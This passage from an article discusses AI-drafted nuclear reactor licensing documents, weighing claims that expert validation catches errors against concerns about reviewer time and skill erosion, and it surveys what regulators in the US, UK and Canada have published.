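The usual reply is that experts check everything. The Department of Energy states its principle as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Jackson Harter, an Idaho scientist who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate Natrium, told Cowboy State Daily that AI might get someone 70 to 90% of the way, but that the expert has to examine the result and is responsible for it. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, NRC official Nicholas Buggs says, "We're always validating", though he seems to mean the NRC's own use of AI, not documents from applicants.

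These replies establish who is responsible but don't show that the experts find the errors. None cites a test in which experts reviewed drafts with planted errors. The reviewers may also be short of time. The US now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025).

An experiment could test both sides' claims. One group of engineers would write a safety analysis themselves, while another corrected an AI draft based on the same sources. Both would then answer questions about the plant's hazards and look for defects planted in a changed design. If the group that corrected the AI draft did as well in less total time, the objection to AI drafting would be much weaker.

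The objection is much weaker when a model checks an analysis that engineers have already written and reviewed, because the engineers have done the reasoning themselves. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting where safety is at stake, which would apparently rule out these extra checks too.

### What nuclear regulators have published

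The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators issued a joint publication on AI in 2024. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) cites it as evidence that regulators were only beginning to set out the implications for nuclear safety. The same paper warns that AI could erode the skills of plant, regulatory and research staff, who are expected to validate the AI's output.

In April 2026, Nuclear News reported that the team behind the 208-page document was seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. FedScoop lists the NRC as a partner in that test, but the Department of Energy does not list it as one. Any NRC role in such work would need clear limits, because the NRC has to judge real applications independently.

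Some existing requirements apply no matter how a company drafts its documents. In the US, an applicant must provide reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The UK regulator's safety assessment principles, published in 2014 and revised in January 2020, require those responsible for a site to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". A correct document is not enough to show that understanding, but an inspector could test for it by asking the company's engineers to explain, without consulting the document, what would happen if a particular pump failed.
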